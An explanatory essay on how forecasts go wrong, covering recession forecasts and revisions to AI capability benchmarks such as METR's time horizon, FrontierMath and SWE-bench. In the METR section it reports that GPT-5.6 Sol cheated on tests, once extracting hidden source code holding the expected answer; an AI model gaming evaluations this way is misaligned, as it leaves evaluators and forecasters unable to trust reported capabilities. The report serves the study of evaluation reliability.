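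When they allowed the slope to differ in recession years, it was only 0.09 for private forecasters, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that forecasters do not update too slowly during recessions. But their regression also has a separate term for recession years, which absorbs an extra downward revision of about 1.6 points, and forecasters in April didn't know which years would be recessions. Among recession years, larger early cuts were not reliably followed by larger later cuts, but forecasters as a whole could still have cut too little by April.

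Predictable revisions to an average forecast also don't prove that individual forecasters are slow. Suppose growth is normally 2% but is heading for 0%, and each forecaster has a private indicator with its own random error. Each forecaster sensibly gives equal weight to the indicator and the normal rate. Across many forecasters the random errors cancel out, so the average indicator is close to 0%, but the average forecast is about 1%. The average forecast will keep falling as forecasters learn from each other and from new data, even though each of them used the evidence they had correctly.

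*Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* finds, mainly for inflation but also for other economic variables, that average forecasts move too little in response to news, while individual forecasters revise too much. This suggests that individual slowness does not cause the predictable revisions, since slow forecasters would revise too little.

### What forecasters are rewarded for

Forecasters may also publish something other than their best estimate. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999), in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, modelled forecasters who all have the same information and agree on the probabilities. Some clients monitor accuracy closely, while others use forecasts only occasionally and go to whoever did best in the previous period. To attract the occasional clients, a forecaster needs to be right when few others are.

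Suppose that 20 forecasters compete for a prize, which those who predict the correct outcome will share equally. They all agree that the chances are 60% for normal growth, 25% for a slowdown and 15% for a recession. If all 20 predict normal growth, each can expect 60%/20 = 3% of the prize. A forecaster who switches to predicting a recession can expect 15% of it. Others will follow until switching no longer pays:

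| Prediction | Probability | Forecasters | Expected share of the prize for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 60% | 12 | 5% |
| Slowdown | 25% | 5 | 5% |
| Recession | 15% | 3 | 5% |

Although the forecasters all agree about the economy, the spread of their predictions now matches the probabilities of the outcomes. The three who predict a recession don't think one is likely, but they will look unusually perceptive if it comes.

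Laster and colleagues found support for the model in 20 years of forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a survey of professional forecasters. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, but many forecasters regularly made predictions far from it. Those whose pay depended most on publicity differed most from the average. However, this incentive doesn't explain why the average forecast misses recessions, because if the predictions match the probabilities of the outcomes, their average is as good as an honest forecast.

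*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that forecasters who want clients to think they are well informed can be pushed towards forecasting the normal rate. Suppose again that growth is normally 2% and that a forecaster's private indicator, which deserves half the weight, shows 0%. The honest forecast is 1%. Clients who expect honesty will infer from it that the indicator showed 0%, and will later judge the forecaster by how close the indicator was to actual growth. But the forecaster expects growth of 1%, so would prefer clients to think the indicator showed 1%, and can give that impression by forecasting 1.5%.

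The same incentive can suppress a recession warning altogether. In the earlier example, a forecaster whose indicator gives a warning still thinks there is a 65% chance of no recession, so predicting one would probably make the forecaster look badly informed. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people with a reputation to protect were more likely to report truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. A 12% base rate leaves much less uncertainty than even odds, so the temptation to hide a warning should be stronger.

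Clients may eventually work out that forecasters are doing this and allow for it. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, once clients have correct expectations, forecasts are no longer biased towards the normal rate but become less precise. For example, a client might learn only that a forecaster is pessimistic, not how pessimistic.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also modelled a contest in which only the most accurate forecaster wins, and found that the forecasts end up too far apart. In their reputation model, clients compare each forecast with the outcome, so a forecaster loses nothing if ten others publish the same number. In a contest, those ten are rivals for one prize, so a forecaster benefits from accepting a larger expected error in exchange for less competition. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both incentives in one framework that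 researchers can fit to real forecasts.

The recession record only modestly supports incentives as the main cause. IMF economists and private forecasters work for different employers and presumably face different rewards, yet their errors have a correlation above 0.9. A special fear of wrongly predicting a recession wouldn't explain why forecasters also underestimate booms, although a general tendency to forecast close to the normal rate would. If forecasters predicted recessions only when they were almost certain, most of those predictions should have been right. Only 14 of the 32 they made in October of the year before were right, which doesn't look like excessive caution, though the sample is small.

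Standard tests for bias can't settle the question either. They assume that an error is equally bad for the forecaster whether the forecast is too high or too low. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* shows that if this assumption is even slightly wrong, the tests can barely distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who has a good reason to avoid errors in one direction.

### Estimating the probability of a new regime

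A regime-switching model accounts directly for the rarity of recessions. It has one pattern of growth for expansions, another for recessions, and a probability of moving between them each quarter. After each new figure, the model uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the economy is in recession.

Suppose that an expansion has a 5% chance of turning into a recession each quarter, and that a recession has a 75% chance of continuing. Weak growth figures appear in 80% of recession quarters and 20% of expansion quarters. If the economy was certainly expanding last quarter and the new figure is weak, the probability of a recession is

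(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%.

Before the next figure arrives, the forecaster has to allow for the chance that a recession has ended or that one has just begun. The probability of a recession is then 0.17 × 0.75 + 0.83 × 0.05, which is again about 17%. A second weak figure raises it to 45%, and a third to 70%. Even with the correct model, a recession becomes more likely than not only after three weak quarters. The forecaster can still publish the 17% after the first weak quarter. That is more than three times the usual risk, and a single growth forecast would largely hide it.

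The model depends on how often recessions start, which is hard to estimate from a single country's history. Three recessions in 60 quarters of expansion give an estimate of 5% a quarter, but the 90% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%. After one weak figure, the probability of a recession would be 4% if the quarterly rate were 1%, and 35% if it were 12%. Pooling data from several countries narrows the interval, if recessions start about equally often in each.

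### Correcting for past errors

If revisions are predictable, a forecaster can make the next one in advance. In the recession years An and colleagues studied, private forecasters cut their forecasts by an average of 2.81 points between October and April. Using An and colleagues' slope of 0.35 and intercept of 0.06, a forecaster in April would have expected a further cut of about 0.9 points. Making that cut in April would have reduced the average overestimate from 2.0 points to about 1.1.

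This backtest, though, estimates the slope from the same forecasts it corrects. Eva and Winkler, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, examined whether models of forecasters' biases could have improved forecasts using only the information available at the time. Most of the models seemed unstable and would not have helped, with a few exceptions, notably a model of constant bias in interest rate forecasts.

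The simplest way to correct a forecast date is to add the forecaster's average past delay. Suppose a forecaster predicted three recoveries, which began 3, 6 and 18 months late. The average delay is nine months, so a reader would move the forecaster's next prediction from June to the following March.

The correction fails if the forecaster anticipates it. If a forecaster has noticed the same pattern and already added nine months, the reader's correction makes the forecast nine months too late. A forecaster who wants readers to believe in June could also name the previous September and let them add the nine months themselves. The OBR has also changed its forecasts in response to past errors. It lowered its medium-term assumption for productivity growth from about 2.2% to 1.25% in the ten years to March 2025, according to the OBR's *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025). The errors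 of its older forecasts are therefore a poor guide to how wrong the newer ones will be.

With few turning points, the average delay is also very uncertain. If delays are roughly normally distributed, the three in the example, which average nine months, give an 80% prediction interval for the next recovery that runs from eight months before the forecast date to 26 months after it.

An average of past delays also leaves out turning points that have not yet happened. In 2016 the OBR forecast that productivity growth would reach 2% in 2019. In November 2025 it no longer expected growth to reach that rate even by 2030. The upturn has no date, so its delay can't be included in the average, even though that delay is already longer than any of the three in the example.

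## METR's time horizon: a capability trend that was re-estimated

The most widely followed trend in AI seems to have sped up, but the test behind it changed at about the same time. The trend comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, investors study METR's chart closely, and OpenAI and Anthropic try to outdo each other's scores on it.

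### How METR computes a time horizon

METR announced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* in March 2025. It had found that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether an AI model can complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that the model is expected to complete half the time. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

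The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If there are no successful attempts, a researcher estimates the length.

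The model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 1. It should then complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. It reaches 80% at a quarter of its horizon, or 30 minutes. With a steepness of 0.5 it would have the same 50% horizon, but an 80% horizon of only 7.5 minutes.

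Because two numbers describe the whole curve, results on very short tasks affect the estimate for very long ones. In an example from METR, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, although it sometimes failed easy tasks. When a METR researcher altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours. The failures on easy tasks had made the curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. For a similar reason, METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, so a forecaster who sees both grow at the same pace learns little from the 80% horizon.

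METR calculates confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and attempts at random and refitting the curve. To get the trend, it plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

### Three vintages

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or every 207 days.

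In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or human completion time of another 53. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

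| Model | Old horizon, in minutes | New horizon, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new value for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 is just below the old confidence interval, which started at 4.0 minutes. The other new values in the table lie within the old intervals, but the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the trend steeper. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old values and 6.5 times on the new ones.

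On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake. Its fitting procedure included regularisation, a penalty on extreme values, which had made every curve too shallow. Suppose a model is known to complete 80% of two-hour tasks. With a steepness of 0.8, its curve falls to 50% at 11.3 hours, but with a steepness of 0.7 it reaches 50% at 14.5 hours. The error affects the strongest models most because the suite has few tasks long enough to show where they start to fail. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

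### New models, new tasks and the start date

METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from 207 days in March 2025 to 89 days in January 2026. The drop has more than one cause, so it does not by itself show that progress became more than twice as fast. METR's figures make it possible to separate the causes. The table gives the doubling time in days.

| Start of the trend | Old tasks | New tasks |
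|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 |

New models account for little of the change in doubling time. By January 2026, METR had tested many more models on the old tasks, and the doubling time since 2019 had only fallen from 207 to 196 days. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 lowers the doubling time from 196 to 109 days on the same tasks. Changing the tasks then lowers it to 89 days.

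The order of these steps affects the result. With a 2019 start, the new tasks make no difference, partly because METR kept the old values for the three earliest models instead of rerunning them. A forecaster who changes the tasks first would therefore attribute the whole fall from 196 to 89 days to the start date. In either order, the start date accounts for at least 87 of the 118 days.

Choosing a later start date is a judgement that the trend had a turning point, and only 11 of the re-estimated models were at the frontier when they came out. It changes no published figure, so it is not a revision. The difference between the old and new columns does reflect a revision, in which METR changed the tasks, re-estimated fewer models and used different software. The software seems to have mattered little, since o3's horizon on the new tasks was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the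 new.

The acceleration was harder to see in real time. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was around 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. He concluded that progress was probably only somewhat faster than before. His figures are for single years, so only roughly comparable with METR's 109 and 89 days for the whole period since 2024. Still, a forecaster who used his pace would have expected every later threshold to take much longer to reach than a forecaster who waited five months.

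All the doubling times in the table predate the March correction. If the correction lowered the newest model's time horizon by 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the number of doublings between them fell from 6.5 to about 6.2, which lengthened the doubling time by 5%.

### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose the milestone is a 50% horizon of 167 hours, about one month of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 320 minutes, or 5.33 hours. The number of doublings still needed is

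log₂(167 / 5.33) = 4.97.

| Doubling time | Time to the threshold | Milestone reached | Delay if the starting value is 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 | 29 days |
| 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 | 42 days |
| 207 days | 1,029 days | September 2028 | 67 days |

The delay in the last column doesn't depend on how far away the threshold is, because a 20% cut to the starting value always adds 0.32 doublings. An error in the pace adds up with every doubling. For a milestone five doublings away, switching from a doubling time of 131 days to 89 brings the date forward by seven months. At the 131-day pace, the starting value would have to triple to have the same effect. At that distance, revisions to the pace therefore matter much more than a correction like the one in March. With only one doubling to go, the two would matter equally, because switching to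 89 days would bring the date forward by 42 days, the same amount that the 20% cut delays it.

Some errors in the level are much larger than 20%. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Because the tasks with the longest listed lengths are the most likely to be overestimated, this noise probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for it could lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%, although METR can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

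*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis from November 2026, found that errors in the human task times affect the estimated horizons more than their doubling time. Changing how those times were treated moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every case tested, while accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or 107 days at the fastest pace in the table and 249 days at the slowest. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

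How much such an error matters depends on the resolution rule. If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, its published figure will still pass 167 hours on the same date, but a model with that score could not yet do a real month of work.

### Linking the old values to the new ones

To link the two versions of METR's suite, Costa fitted a line to seven models with values from both:

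log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon).

If b is 1, every horizon changes by the same percentage and the pace stays the same. Costa estimates b at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new scale. Dividing the old doubling time of 109 days by 1.206 gives 90 days, close to the 89 that METR calculated directly. The ends of the interval give 78 and 107 days, which would put the work-month milestone between December 2026 and May 2027.

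With seven models, one unusual result can shift the line. When Costa left out one model at a time, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. He calculated that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 with 80% probability would take about 31 shared models. At a doubling time of 131 days, a departure of that size would bring the work-month milestone forward by two months, more than the 20% cut in level would delay it.

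METR's published values suggest that the change in slope comes mostly from older, weaker models. Among the five 2025 models in the table of revised horizons, the slope is only about 1.03. The horizon doubled 2.4 times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 in both versions. The revision would therefore have barely changed a trend extrapolated only from 2025 models, though five models are too few to rule out a steeper slope.

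Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact. Random errors in them would normally make the fitted slope too flat, so the true slope could be steeper than 1.206. But the two suites share many tasks, so the errors in the old and new values are probably correlated, and it's unclear how much this affects the slope.

Adding other published data would not help much, because most of it also comes from METR, which produced 52 of the 71 quantitative records in Costa's audit. Forecasts built on those records can agree because they share METR's tasks and scoring, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. The audit is a single-author preprint with a hand-picked sample of models, and its percentages don't describe AI evaluation as a whole.

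### When models outgrow the test

METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report, a month after releasing it. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for the time horizon of Opus 4.6, released in February, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is about METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, so the data were compatible with anything from almost no progress in two and a half months to more than three doublings.

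This makes forecasts harder to judge later. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she considered the forecast much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours, a range that includes Cotra's median, were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are in that range, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30 hours.

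METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Treating that as exactly 16 would make progress look slower than it is. Suppose four models come out 100 days apart, with true horizons of 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and the test can't measure horizons above 16 hours. A line fitted to the recorded values of 4, 8, 16 and 16 gives a doubling time of 143 days instead of 100. Leaving out every model that scores above the limit also biases the trend, because strong models then stay in the data only if they happen to score low.

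Statisticians call a value like this censored. A forecaster normally calculates how probable a model's measurement would be under each possible trend. For a model at the limit, the forecaster instead uses the probability that its horizon is above 16 hours. The table does this for Mythos Preview, starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes and assuming that models typically deviate from the trend by half a doubling.

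| Doubling time | Horizon expected on 8 May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview | Probability of more than 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 36 hours | 99% |
| 89 days | 19 hours | 71% |
| 131 days | 13 hours | 26% |
| 207 days | 9 hours | 6% |

The result is about 12 times as probable if the horizon doubles every 89 days as it is if the horizon doubles every 207 days, so it is strong evidence against the old pace. It barely distinguishes 89 days from 60, because both make a horizon above 16 hours likely. Since the result is only a lower bound on the horizon, it can rule out slow trends but not fast ones.

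In June 2026, cheating made it hard to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating, and considered none of these estimates reliable.

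The highest figure is above the 167-hour threshold, which would mean the work-month milestone had already passed. The lowest is 3.9 doublings below the threshold, or almost a year away at one doubling every 89 days. Averaging the three figures would hide this disagreement. A forecaster can enter the result as an interval that starts at 11.3 hours and has no firm upper end. Such an interval has little influence on the fitted trend. The resolution rule should also state in advance how to count cheating and what happens if METR publishes only a lower bound.

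### Objections to the measure

Witkin's main complaints in *Against the METR graph* are that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small and biased group of people. Few of the tasks penalise mistakes, for example, and none involves working with anyone else. METR accepts much of the first complaint. It says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that an eight-hour horizon is closer to what a new hire could do in a day than what an experienced employee could. On the second, METR replies that the people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This suggests that they are competent, but not that they are typical. Both complaints bear more on what a 167-hour horizon on METR's scale would mean in practice than on when METR will report one.

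*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique, makes a related argument using data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google, where time horizons appear to be much shorter.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also challenges the date directly, showing that four models of progress fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well but give very different forecasts. METR defends a constant doubling time on the grounds that it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But METR made that comparison in March 2025, using AI models released by then, so it can't settle which trajectory best fits the newer data. The three dates calculated for the work-month milestone all assume a constant doubling time, so their spread doesn't include uncertainty about the trajectory.

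A few tasks can also change the horizon estimate substantially. About 15% of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR thinks the scores are genuine and come from a few machine-learning tasks of a type the model does well on. Removing the public tasks still lowers the estimate by 0.7 doublings, or about 66 days at the fastest pace.

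METR's chart also omits some of the strongest models. In August 2026 it had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR sometimes skips a release. METR may therefore be late to report the first model that passes a threshold, or may never test it.

### The November 2026 update

By September 2026, METR was relying on other tests for new models. METR (2026) used five tasks to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another asked the model to assess a set of arguments. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

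On 20 November, METR published a new version of its chart in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

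Longer tasks should raise the limit on what METR can measure. But the open-ended tasks change what the horizon measures, so a model that struggles with them could receive a lower value than before without having become worse. Anyone who forecast 167 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 now needs a resolution rule that states which suite counts, and models scored on both suites to convert the threshold.

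## FrontierMath and SWE-bench: benchmarks corrected after use

In May 2026, a Google system called the AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. Between the two results, Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, corrected it, and the Google system scores about 76% on the corrected version. Roughly 28 points of the 40-point gap between the two scores came from the correction. Epoch had to replace problems because many of them were wrong, whereas METR replaced its tasks because models were outgrowing them.

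### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath problems can take researchers hours or days. A model submits its answer as a short Python function, which a program compares with the answer key. Tiers 1 to 3 originally had 300 problems, and the research-level Tier 4 had 50.

Epoch's estimate of how many problems had errors rose steeply:

| Date | Basis | Share of problems with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original release | Second review of a random sample | About 5% |
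| October 2025 | Uncorrected errors known at the time | 2% |
| 11 May 2026 | AI-assisted review, before human checks were complete | About a third |
| 12 June 2026 | Corrected version released | 42% |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI's description of the original benchmark, and the May figure from a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. According to the changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4 for version 2. It also removed five problems from the lower tiers, leaving 295, and seven from Tier 4, leaving 43. The errors affected 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, or 38%.

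In benchmark results, a problem with a wrong answer key looks the same as one that is too hard. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled more than 100 runs of various models and found that 57% of the private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved at least once. It estimated that further runs of the same models would keep that share below 70%. It also gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. Allowing for errors in 10% of problems, it concluded that about 20% were probably beyond the models of the time. The true error rate in those tiers was 43%, so some of the problems that seemed too hard probably had errors instead.

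Some of the affected problems were still solvable despite their errors. If none had been, the pooled models would have solved almost every sound problem by October 2025, which is hard to believe because Fable 5 still missed 13% of the corrected problems in June 2026.

### The same models on both versions

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on version 2 and that their ranking stayed similar. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, collects Tier 4 scores for two systems on both versions.

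If models fail every flawed problem, a published score can be corrected by dividing it by the share of sound problems:

corrected score = published score / (1 − share of flawed problems).

Epoch tested models on the 48 private problems of the original Tier 4. Seven were later removed and up to 12 corrected, so about 29, or 60%, were sound. The formula assumes that a model would solve the corrected problems as often as the others.

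| System | Version 1 | Predicted by the formula | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 59% | 72.5% |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 48% | 79% | 75.6% |

The corrections alone can explain the increase in the Google system's score, but probably not all of GPT-5.5's increase. GPT-5.5 had solved 17 of the 48 problems. If it had also solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have 29 out of 41, or 71%, still slightly below its reported score. Chance may account for the rest. The version 2 score has an error margin of 7 points, and results vary between runs. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but only four were the same. The settings may also have differed, and the Google system ran on version 1 without the usual computing limits.

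A forecaster who had trusted an error rate of 10% would have corrected GPT-5.5's score from 35% to only 39%. Unlike the noise in first GDP figures, these errors push every score down, so pulling a surprising score towards an average would not remove them.

### From 5% to 97.6%

*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best Tier 4 score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The first score is from the original test and the second is from version 2, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems. The other two problems in version 2 are public. On the original test, a model that failed every flawed problem could have scored at most about 60%.

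The correction has little effect on the lowest scores. AI World reported an early Tier 4 score of 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 problems. Three out of 29 sound problems is 10%, so the errors lowered the score by at most about four points. They would have lowered the highest scores by nearly 40 points. A chart that joins the two versions therefore exaggerates recent progress much more than it understates the starting level.

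To plot the full rise in scores on one scale, Epoch would need to rerun old models on the corrected problem set. It has rerun only a selection of notable models, according to a post reproduced in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each problem comes from an issue that developers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its own fix must pass tests that it can't see. Many of the original problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10% of those were still flawed.

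In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the problems explained this small gain. OpenAI reviewed the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

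Reviewers judged 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%) to be materially flawed. In 49 of them, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. One project's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description doesn't mention, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests check for behavior that isn't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining seven have other flaws.

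OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the Django software project had added it around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different developers. It gave GPT-5 the problem, the original fix and the tests, and allowed it up to 15 turns to get a model to reveal what it remembered. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much of this information. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word when given only a problem's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code. These examples show that the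 models had memorised some solutions, but not how much this had raised their scores.

### A ceiling of 84%

The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the benchmark (59.4% of 27.6%). A model that failed all of them and solved every other problem would score about 84%, so any higher score must include some flawed problems. A model that scores 90%, for example, has passed at least 32 of them.

A model that solves the flawed problems may remember the original fixes. But OpenAI described these problems as extremely difficult or impossible, and a model could solve the difficult ones without remembering the fixes. It might guess `get_annotation` because it is a natural name, or notice and repair the two neighbouring bugs in the mathematics library. A programmer who knew Django well could also remember `edit_only` without having seen the test. The ceiling therefore depends on the model, and one that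 reliably passes the 31 problems GPT-5.2 solved could reach 90%.

The auditors may also have judged too harshly. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the original projects reviewed 31 patches covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the automated tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few issues, the 95% interval for that share runs up to 19%. The maintainers came from only three of the 12 projects, and they judged whether they would accept a patch into their own code, which is a stricter standard than whether it works.

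A contaminated model can also score below 84%. For example, a model that had memorized 31 flawed problems and solved 374 of the 418 others would score 81%.

### How the ceiling changes a forecast

Scores on a benchmark often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again near the top. The usual formula is

score = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where c is the ceiling, k is the pace, t is the date and m is the date on which the score reaches half the ceiling. On this curve, the ratio score/(c − score) grows by the same factor in every equal period.

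Suppose the best score was 40% six months ago and is 60% today. With a ceiling of 100%, the ratio of the score to the gap below the ceiling rose from 40/60 to 60/40, a factor of 2.25. At that rate, it takes another 7.3 months to reach 80/20, which is a score of 80%. With a ceiling of 84%, the ratio rose faster, from 40/44 to 60/24, but it has to reach 80/4 for the same score, which takes another 12.3 months.

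| Assumed ceiling | Score in six months | Time until the score reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 7.3 months |
| 90% | 75% | 9.1 months |
| 84% | 73% | 12.3 months |
| 81% | 72% | 18.6 months |

All four curves fit the two known scores perfectly. Even six months later, the curves with ceilings of 100% and 84% are less than four points apart, and a score of 75% on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. Scores will therefore provide little information about the ceiling until they are close to it. Auditing the problems is a quicker way to estimate the ceiling, but the lower the ceiling, the more a small error in it changes the forecast. Lowering it from 84% to 81% makes the predicted date more than six months later.

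The assumed ceiling also affects how to interpret the slowdown in scores before February 2026. When the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%, the ratio of the score to the points remaining below the ceiling grew by a factor of 1.4 if the ceiling is 100%, but by 3.2 if it is 84%. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% could have mistaken the approach to the ceiling for a turning point in AI progress.

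### The replacement was flawed too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public problems in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it had adopted the benchmark for its dashboard. Within eight months, the best score on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

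In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public problems were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 problems. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged problem and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI did not name a successor, and the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its coding index a few weeks earlier.

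The engineers counted 249 broken problems, and a model that failed all of them could score at most 66%. The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 problems, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249. Memorisation is a less convincing explanation here, because OpenAI had found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro and no model that could reproduce a complete fix.

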